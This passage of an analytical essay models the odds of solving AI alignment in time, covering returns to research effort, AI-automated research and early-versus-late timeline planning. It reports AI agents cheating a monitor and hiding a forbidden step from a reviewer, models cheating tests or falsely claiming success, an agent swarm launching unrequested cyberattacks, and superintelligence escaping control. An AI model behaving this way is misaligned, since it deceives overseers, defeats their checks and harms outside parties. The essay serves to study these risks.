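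An hour of an agent's work cost about $4, against $150 for a human researcher, so the same money buys about 37 times as many hours. This ratio is not an estimate of m, because the $4 covers only the cost of running the agent, and the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and picking the best favours lucky scores. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not regard the results as a direct comparison between agents and humans.

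The multiplier also depends on how much of the work agents can take over. If agents make nine tenths of the work 100 times faster and people must still do the last tenth, research as a whole becomes 1/(0.1 + 0.9/100), or about 9, times faster. The benchmarks made this experiment easy to automate. Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow on failures that appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, because each test then requires a long, expensive run.

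A monitor also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). Usually an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but some agents built training data to imitate the benchmarks or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of the study's reported methods came from these attempts, although Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

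Agents speed up work on capabilities as well. Amodei attributes the faster progress since about the summer of 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. If AI made both kinds of research 10 times faster, the deadline would arrive 10 times sooner, and alignment research would reach the same Z by then as it would have without AI's help. The chance of success rises only if AI speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research. Chen and colleagues worry that AI may speed up capabilities research more, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

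### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

People who work on alignment disagree greatly about how hard it is. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, illustrated this in a well-known chart whose horizontal axis runs from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P vs NP" to "impossible". Each curve shows how one group spreads its belief across these difficulties. The curve for Anthropic's view peaks between "steam engine" and "Apollo", with a smaller peak near "impossible".

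The table below converts some of these marks into rough amounts of effort. The estimates are again chatbot-assisted guesses. The steam engine row counts only the work of making engines safe, from about 1700 to 1900, and the Apollo row counts all the rocketry leading up to the Moon landings. The last column shows how long the alignment field would take to reach each total from 10,000 researcher-years, at 21 per cent growth.

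| Project | Effort (person-years) | Multiple of alignment effort to date | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 | 1.5 to 3 | 2 to 6 |
| Apollo | 3.5 million | 350 | 31 |
| P versus NP | 3,000 to 6,000, still unsolved | not known | not known |

The third row shows that a problem's position on the chart depends on more than the effort spent on it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have put less work into P versus NP than engineers put into safe boilers, but P versus NP sits further right because it seems to need a new idea and few people are able to look for one. A government therefore could not solve it by spending as it did on Apollo.

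The first two rows fit the box model. With an upper limit of 100 million researcher-years, the box puts 12 per cent of its probability below the high estimate for steam engine safety and 64 per cent below Apollo. The second peak on Anthropic's curve corresponds to 1 − p, the chance that no plausible effort would be enough. The main peak is narrower than the box, and a log-normal curve would fit it better.

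Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment work for flaws, used the chart to explain his worries. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, he thinks alignment is about as hard as the steam engine or easier, and he expects them to succeed. He worries about harder problems, above all supervising systems that are smarter than the people checking them.

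Michael Dickens, whose spending model appeared earlier, doubts even the optimistic half of this. He points out that Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but the first steam-powered vehicle did not come until 1769. Its inventor, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, gave it no brakes because no earlier steam device had needed them. He is said to have driven it into a wall, but he could have tried again. Dickens imagines a developer that has aligned one AI system well and then builds a superintelligence, on which the old methods fail in some way that a little tinkering would have fixed. If the superintelligence escapes first, the developer has no chance to make the fix.

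In Dickens's other scenario, a company knows how to align its systems but skips the work because a competitor is close behind. Effort counts towards Z only if the developer has time to apply the results. Even if alignment turns out to be easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, he puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10 per cent, a figure he calls off-the-cuff.

In his analogy, engineers learned to make boilers safe partly from two centuries of explosions, which the table leaves out. The 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work might have achieved much less without those accidents to learn from.

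According to Transformer's news article *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. He thinks no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because progress has been smooth and new models need so much capital. He left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in doing more speculative alignment work.

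An incident in July 2026 can support either view. A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Nobody was hurt, and developers across the industry learned something from it, as Garriga-Alonso would expect. But Amodei fears that a more capable swarm that was no worse aligned could have done catastrophic damage. Dickens and the optimists disagree mainly about whether accidents will stay small until the methods are good enough, and the box model has no input for this.

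### Whether anyone would recognise a solution

The threshold model assumes that everyone soon knows whether a problem has been solved, as they do with a mathematical conjecture. With alignment, developers could believe that they have a solution when they don't.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could happen even if the AI agents doing the research have no hidden aims. They describe the product of alignment research as an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Researchers can't test this by releasing a dangerous system and watching what it does. They have to infer it from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or probes of a model's internal workings, and people may systematically misjudge how much this evidence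 proves.

Combining evidence is another source of error. Suppose five pieces of evidence each have a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all five mislead is 1 in 100,000. If all five rest on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and they would all mislead if it were, the chance is at least 1 in 20. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to share more such assumptions than human research, because the agents have the same training and internal parameters. Training on human approval also tends to leave the errors that human reviewers are least likely to notice.

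Their argument limits the use of m. More AI labour produces more findings, but if errors in them are hard to see, it can also make the case for an unsafe system more convincing. Early signs of this problem appear on tasks that people can check. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples.

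The model can be extended to include errors in assessing whether alignment has been solved. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that alignment is solved by the deadline and, if it is not, a 20 per cent chance that the assessment wrongly indicates that it is. Developers would then deploy a misaligned system 15 per cent of the time. If they also approve every real solution, three in eight of their approvals are mistakes. Raising the chance of a solution by 2 percentage points would reduce mistaken deployments by 0.4 points, whereas halving the assessment's error rate would reduce them by 7.5 points. Work on telling whether a system is aligned can therefore be worth more than work on aligning it, provided that developers would hold back a system that failed the assessment.

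Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. One is to train agents on research tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't. The other, scalable oversight, breaks a task that is hard to judge into smaller ones that people or weaker AI systems can judge reliably. Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, who says basic versions of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected, though he thinks too little effort has gone into them.

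The same uncertainty affects z. The formula assumes that all work so far has failed, but nobody knows whether existing methods would be enough for a much more capable system. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that they would. The chance of having a solution in five years then rises from 8 per cent to 27 per cent, but each extra year of research adds a fifth less to that chance. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is optimistic in this way. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction if alignment research makes no further progress from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. If he is right, all future alignment research can reduce that risk by at most 8 percentage points.

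### A target that moves

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says the field is still working in "easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman. If the problem gets harder as systems grow more capable, D is not fixed. For example, if the effort needed to align the newest systems rises by 10 per cent a year while total effort rises by 21 per cent, research gains on the problem only about half as fast as it would with a fixed D. With p at 1, an extra year then adds 1 point instead of 2. If the difficulty grows as fast as the effort, an extra year adds nothing.

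This strengthens the case for slowing capabilities, because a slowdown would make the difficulty grow more slowly as well as delay the deadline. A slowdown would also give alignment research a better chance of keeping up, which is how Amodei describes the aim of pacing.

One reply is to define the problem as aligning whichever systems exist at the deadline. Its difficulty is then a single unknown number again, and the growth is part of why that number is so uncertain. This keeps the formula but makes z doubtful, since work on weak models may contribute little to solving the problem at the deadline. Greenblatt says that much of what works now starts to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

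Another reply is that developers can go in small steps, with each generation of AI systems helping to align the next. Leike thinks safeguards can improve gradually alongside the models. However, every step still has to succeed. If each step independently has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that six in a row succeed is about 74 per cent.

Small steps also take calendar time, which researcher-years do not measure. Suppose a solution needs four stages of research, each taking at least 18 months and showing what the next should study. With a deadline five years away, the chance of success is zero however many people join the field. If the deadline is two years later, the formula applies and gives a chance of about 12 per cent with the inputs used above. In that case a delay is worth much more than the gain per year calculated earlier, and AI labour helps only if it shortens the stages.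 A strict sequence is probably too pessimistic, because researchers can sometimes overlap stages or guess ahead, but work that depends on future models has to wait for them.

### Partial solutions

A partly aligned AI system may still be safer than an unaligned one, whereas proving half of a conjecture leaves it open. Greenblatt wrote that risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. This seems closer to Cotton-Barratt's account of a field with many problems than to a single threshold. The formula can describe it if we read its result as the expected share of the risk that research removes, instead of the chance of removing all of it.

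That reading works best if each solved problem reduces the risk on its own. If one remaining failure can cause a catastrophe, every failure has to be prevented. With ten possible independent failures and a 90 per cent chance of preventing each, the chance of preventing all ten is 35 per cent. Chen and colleagues scored methods in a similar way, combining benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

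The probability of success also depends on how safe AI systems must be. AI researcher Stuart Russell has said that companies would need to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to levels people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroid strikes. Reducing risk a millionfold takes about 20 halvings. If each halving required doubling the total research effort, the field would need about a million times its present total. The threshold model is more accurate for a goal this strict, because even a lot of partial progress would not reach it.

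### Levels of technique, and which part gets the effort

*How difficult is AI Alignment?* by Sammy Martin instead ranks difficulty on ten levels, by the kind of technique that would be enough. At level 1, AI systems behave well by default. At levels 2 and 3, feedback on a system's behaviour from people or other AI systems is enough, and developers already use these methods. Levels 4 to 7 assume that a system may learn to deceive its overseers, so developers need scalable oversight, tools for reading a model's internal processes and, at the hardest of these levels, experiments on dangerous systems in containment. Level 8 requires theory worked out in advance, level 9 requires replacing today's kind of AI, and at level 10 alignment is impossible.

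The levels are related to effort, though they don't measure it directly. Martin expects both making progress and checking it to take much more effort at each successive level. If each level took ten times as much effort as the one below, someone who thought the levels equally likely would have a log-uniform prior over effort. The probability of level 10 would be 1 − p, and the probability of the lowest levels would be the chance that present methods are enough. Martin gives no such figures, though, and the effort needed to jump to a new paradigm may not be measurable in researcher-years.

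A commenter on the scale suggested that AI help could even out the effort required across levels, since feedback from AI systems already makes some of the more complex methods about as easy to apply as the simpler ones. Martin agreed that it could, but said the difficulty then moves to aligning the AI system that does the work. If it takes level 6 methods to make that system's research trustworthy, developers need those methods before they can use its help.

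The levels also affect what researchers should work on now. Olah suggested starting with techniques slightly beyond the current state of the art and moving up from there, much as researchers in a field solve easy problems first. Martin thinks this is sensible for people who expect alignment to be fairly easy. For people who expect it to be hard, better versions of the easy techniques might do harm, because they could hide a system's faults without removing them, while making it more capable.

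The box model gives a rough idea of how much the choice of work could matter. Suppose that only 1,000 of the 10,000 researcher-years so far went into the hard part of the problem, that success depends on solving that part, and that the upper limit is 100 million. With p at 0.8, the next year adds 1.3 points to the chance of success if the hard part keeps receiving a tenth of the work. If it received half of the next year's work, the gain would be 5 points, nearly four times as much. The calculation assumes that researchers who now improve existing methods would be equally good at the hard part, and that they could make progress on it before superhuman systems exist to study.

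## Whether to prepare for early or late deadlines

The chance of solving alignment in time depends on the deadline, but nobody knows when AI will become capable enough to need a solution. Researchers therefore have to choose which possible date to prepare for. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied logarithmic returns to this choice and argued that early dates deserve more weight than their probability alone would give them.

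### The extra weight of an early deadline

Under logarithmic returns, one more unit of work raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to 1/Z, where Z is the total effort by the deadline (r in Cotton-Barratt's notation). Z, rather than today's total, determines how much work done now helps, because that work still counts at the deadline.

If alignment research totals 10,000 researcher-years and keeps growing by 21 per cent a year, the total will be about 26,000 in five years and 450,000 in 20. An extra researcher-year now therefore adds about 17 times as much to the chance of success if the deadline is in five years than if it is in 20. Someone who thinks the later deadline is ten times as likely should still prefer to prepare for the earlier one.

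Researchers don't have to choose between early and late deadlines if their work is equally useful for both, but Cotton-Barratt thought the two usually call for different work. If AI comes soon, researchers have to look for solutions directly, perhaps by guessing what kind of system will need them. If it comes later, they might do better to persuade others to join the field, which could take decades to produce results. Also, only people working today can prepare for an early date, while many others will have time to prepare for a late one.

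### The direct model

Cotton-Barratt counted AI with roughly human-level general abilities as early if it arrived within 20 years, by about 2035, and as late if it arrived in the following five decades. He left out later dates because work done in 2015 would probably matter less for them.

His direct model assumes that extra work now has no effect on how much work other people do. It compares a unit of work aimed at the early case with a unit aimed at the late one:

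Early value / late value = odds of early against late × relevance ratio × (late Z / early Z)

The relevance ratio accounts for nearsightedness, meaning that people can predict what will be useful soon better than what will be useful in 40 years. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The last row of the table is for his other model.

| Quantity | Estimates | Median |
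|---|---|---|
| Odds of early against late AI | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, early against late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, late against early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, late against early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, work aimed at early AI was worth about 3.3 times as much as work aimed at late AI (0.22 × 1.5 × 10), even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

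This figure applies to the next unit of work, not the whole budget. If researchers shifted work to the early case until its total was a third of the late total instead of a tenth, an additional unit of each kind of work would be equally valuable.

The ratio of total work is also easy to overestimate. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the model needs the average of 1/Z, not 1 divided by the average of Z. Suppose the late total is equally likely to be 5 or 50 times the early one. The average is 27.5 times, but using the averages of 1/Z gives a ratio of only about 9, because late work is worth far more if few others work on the problem.

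The simple version leaves out the range of difficulty people think plausible in each case. If that range covers six orders of magnitude in one case and three in the other, the answer changes by a factor of two at most.

### The growth model

The growth model makes the opposite assumption, that one person's work leads others to do more, so the total grows exponentially from whatever people have already done. Adding 1 per cent to the total today leaves it 1 per cent higher at any later date. Under logarithmic returns, a 1 per cent increase raises the chance of success by the same amount however large the total is, so the benefit of extra work today doesn't depend on the date of the deadline.

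In the earlier example, one extra researcher-year grows into 2.6 by the five-year deadline and 45 by the 20-year deadline. The larger number exactly makes up for the larger total. What remains is how much each case has already received, because a unit of work is a bigger proportional increase where less has been done:

Early value / late value = odds of early against late × (late work so far / early work so far)

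The medians give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the late case is worth about 1.5 times as much.

Cotton-Barratt did not believe either model's assumption about other people. The growth model also assumes that growth never levels off before the deadline, which favours late work, and that work on one case never stimulates work on the other, which could favour either. He expected the truth to lie between the two models, and concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude and that an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat a typical one in the other. He thought the results weakly supported giving more attention to early AI.

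### How often the estimates reverse the answer

The estimates behind the medians vary widely. If we keep the odds at 0.22 and combine each estimate of relevance with each estimate of total work, early work is worth more than late work under the direct model in 19 of the 25 combinations. Five of the six exceptions use the lowest estimate of the work ratio, 1.4. Early work is worth more in 17 combinations at the lowest odds, 0.17, and in all 25 at the highest, 1.7. Across all the estimates, early work is worth between about an eighth as much as late work and about 150 times as much.

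The growth model's answer is less certain. At odds of 0.22, late work is better under three of the five estimates of past work, and early work is better under the other two. At odds of 1.7, early work is better under all five.

These counts treat every combination as equally plausible, but one person's estimates probably depend on one another. Someone who expects AI safety to become a huge field may also think that past work focused heavily on the late case. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could change the answer from clearly early to clearly late.

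He also looked for biases that might distort the balance. People like problems that are close and concrete, which would draw them to the early case, but they also hate looking silly. If someone thinks early AI has a 1 per cent chance, their work on it has a 99 per cent chance of looking like a waste of time afterwards. He thought this second effect was stronger, and that too few people were preparing for early AI.

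### Field-building first

Cotton-Barratt was partly replying to a colleague, Ord, who wrote *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* in July 2014. Ord argued that people should spend the following decade mainly on choosing a direction, improving their skills and organisations, and recruiting, and leave most research on specific risks until later.

His main reason was nearsightedness, the difficulty of telling years ahead which work will matter. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety might learn that another risk was more important, that a different part of the problem mattered, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers would also have better tools. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. Money, influence and trained people are safer investments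 because they can be redirected to whatever turns out to matter.

Ord also suggested that an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although growing too fast might change the movement's values or make it collapse. He still saw a case for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, earns academic respect or helps with fundraising. Some research also has to be done in stages that cannot overlap, but he was unsure how many years ahead people would need to start.

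Cotton-Barratt accepted these points but replied that they depend on there being enough time. Ord relied on a survey in which the experts' median estimate for when there would be an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. If AI arrives in ten years instead, much of the field-building will not have helped by then, and nobody can go back and do the missing research.

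The choice depends mainly on whether work done now increases the amount of work done later. On the median estimates, an hour spent on the late case has to turn into 3.3 hours by the deadline to match an hour of direct work on the early one. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), estimate that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. If an hour of field-building compounds at 10 per cent, it becomes about 11 hours in 25 years but only 3 in 12. At 25 per cent, it becomes about 15 hours in 12 years. Ord's case was therefore much safer with the deadlines expected in 2014 than with one a decade away, unless recruitment is going very well.

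The best deadline to prepare for can also differ between people. MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on early dates, because a short period leaves no time to train replacements. They advise funders to plan for 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a short period, and a slower transition might let funders pay for large amounts of human-level AI labour.

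### If returns are not logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt warned that his models' results depended heavily on logarithmic returns. The table shows the direct model's results under other assumptions, with the odds still at 0.22, the relevance ratio at 1.5 and ten times as much work in the late case.

| Returns to effort | Gain from a unit of work, early against late | Early value / late value |
|---|---|---|
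| Constant | 1 | 0.33 |
| Marginal gain falls as 1/√Z | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Logarithmic (marginal gain falls as 1/Z) | 10 | 3.3 |
| Marginal gain falls as 1/Z^1.5 | 32 | 10 |
| Log-normal difficulty, standard deviation a factor of 10 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Log-normal difficulty, standard deviation a factor of 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.23 |

The last two rows assume that the median difficulty equals the late total. Someone who is unsure of the difficulty by a factor of ten still prefers early work. Someone who knows it to within a factor of about three thinks the early deadline will almost certainly come before enough work is done, so they prepare for the late one. The case for early work therefore depends on being very unsure how hard the problem is.

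### The odds in 2026

People now disagree about whether AGI will arrive within about five years, so the 20-year boundary no longer separates the cases they argue about. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. Even these relatively cautious forecasters give about even odds that it arrives in the next 24 years, compared with 0.22 for the next 20 in Cotton-Barratt's survey. By contrast, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

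Ord's estimates have stayed in the middle of this range. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, with a 1 in 5 chance that it comes within five years. In August 2026 he gave the podcast host Robert Wiblin the same median, but could not rule out that such AI would come in nine months.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecasts earlier dates. Ord reads his forecast from earlier in 2026 as a 28 per cent chance of AI that matches top experts at nearly everything before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the same group posted in November, gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

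The next table shows the direct model's results for these odds, with the relevance ratio still at 1.5. If total effort grows by 21 per cent a year, it rises tenfold in 12 years and threefold in about six, so the last two columns are for late deadlines 12 and about six years after the early one.

| Forecast | "Early" means | Odds of early against late | Value ratio, late deadline 12 years after early | Value ratio, late deadline 6 years after early |
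|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's median (2015) | Within 20 years | 0.22 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Ord | Within 5 years | 0.25 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Kokotajlo, before the November update | By January 2029 | 0.39 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Lifland and colleagues, low end | Before 2028 | 0.54 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Lifland and colleagues, high end | Before 2028 | 1.9 | 28 | 8.4 |

Ord's odds for five years are close to the 2015 odds for 20 years, so his forecast gives nearly the same answer with a much nearer deadline. The forecasts define AI's arrival differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

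The bottom rows rely on evidence that few people have seen. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of a report from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI development was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of internal AI use at OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than such forecasts project, and that the gap is widening.

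Forecasters have mostly erred in the other direction, however. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting) had underestimated progress the most, and experts had also underestimated it. This is a reason to doubt a median of 2050, though it doesn't show that 2027 is right.

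MacAskill and Taylor consider how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, which the direct model omits. They think a very early arrival makes it more likely that a few people seize power. Taylor's estimates imply that success is worth 29 per cent more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 than in 2027, and MacAskill's imply 54 per cent more. Either figure would reverse Ord's ratio of 1.1 in the last column but none of the larger ratios. MacAskill and Taylor say they could easily have reached the opposite ranking on a different day.

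More seriously, the early deadline may come before total effort reaches the minimum a solution needs. In that case the 1/Z weight does not apply, because one more researcher-year would achieve nothing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of an AI system that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and knows of no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it that year. On this view, early work should go into gaining time. He also rejects plans that fail if AI takes longer than expected.

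Ord likewise wants governments and academics to hedge more against early AI, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may be betting on it rather than hedging. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and he puts the chance that this is too late at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first. He accepts that direct work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

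### What it is worth to know the deadline

A funder could also pay for better forecasts. In the direct model, someone who doesn't know the date prepares for early AI and gets nothing if it comes late. Someone who knows the date also gets the value of late work when AI comes late. With the 2015 medians, late work is worth 1/3.3 as much as early work, so knowing the date adds 30 per cent. If late work is worth only 1/28 as much, as in the table above, knowing the date adds less than 4 per cent.

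This calculation assumes that work for one date is useless for the other. Cook (2022) estimated the gain without this assumption in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, using the spending model he had built with Corlouer. He compared forecasts with medians of 2027 and 2039.

A funder who switched from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one, and spent accordingly, raised the discounted chance of success by 40 per cent. The opposite switch raised it by 20 per cent. These are relative gains, so a 40 per cent gain would raise a 10 per cent chance to 14 per cent. The figures summarise two versions of the model at medium difficulty. The version about money gave gains of 35 and 20 per cent, and the one about the community's people and skills gave 45 and 18 per cent. Switching to the earlier forecast probably gained more because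 a funder who saves for a late date may still hold most of the money if AGI arrives early.

Cook's discussion of his wider results suggests the opposite. He found the greatest gains in the hard case, for a funder who is very confident of an early date but wrong, and he thought forecasting work was most useful to people already convinced that AI was near. The 40 and 20 per cent figures therefore don't show which mistake is worse in general.

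Changing the probability of the early forecast by less than 10 percentage points gained almost nothing, since a funder who finds the two forecasts about equally likely already follows a schedule that suits both dates fairly well. Cook based this analysis on his own guesses for the inputs and was less confident in it than in his earlier spending results. He also thought donors should spend more whichever forecast they believed.

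The gains from certainty are an upper limit. Ord expects the date to remain uncertain until shortly before AI's effects arrive, when only blunt responses will be possible.
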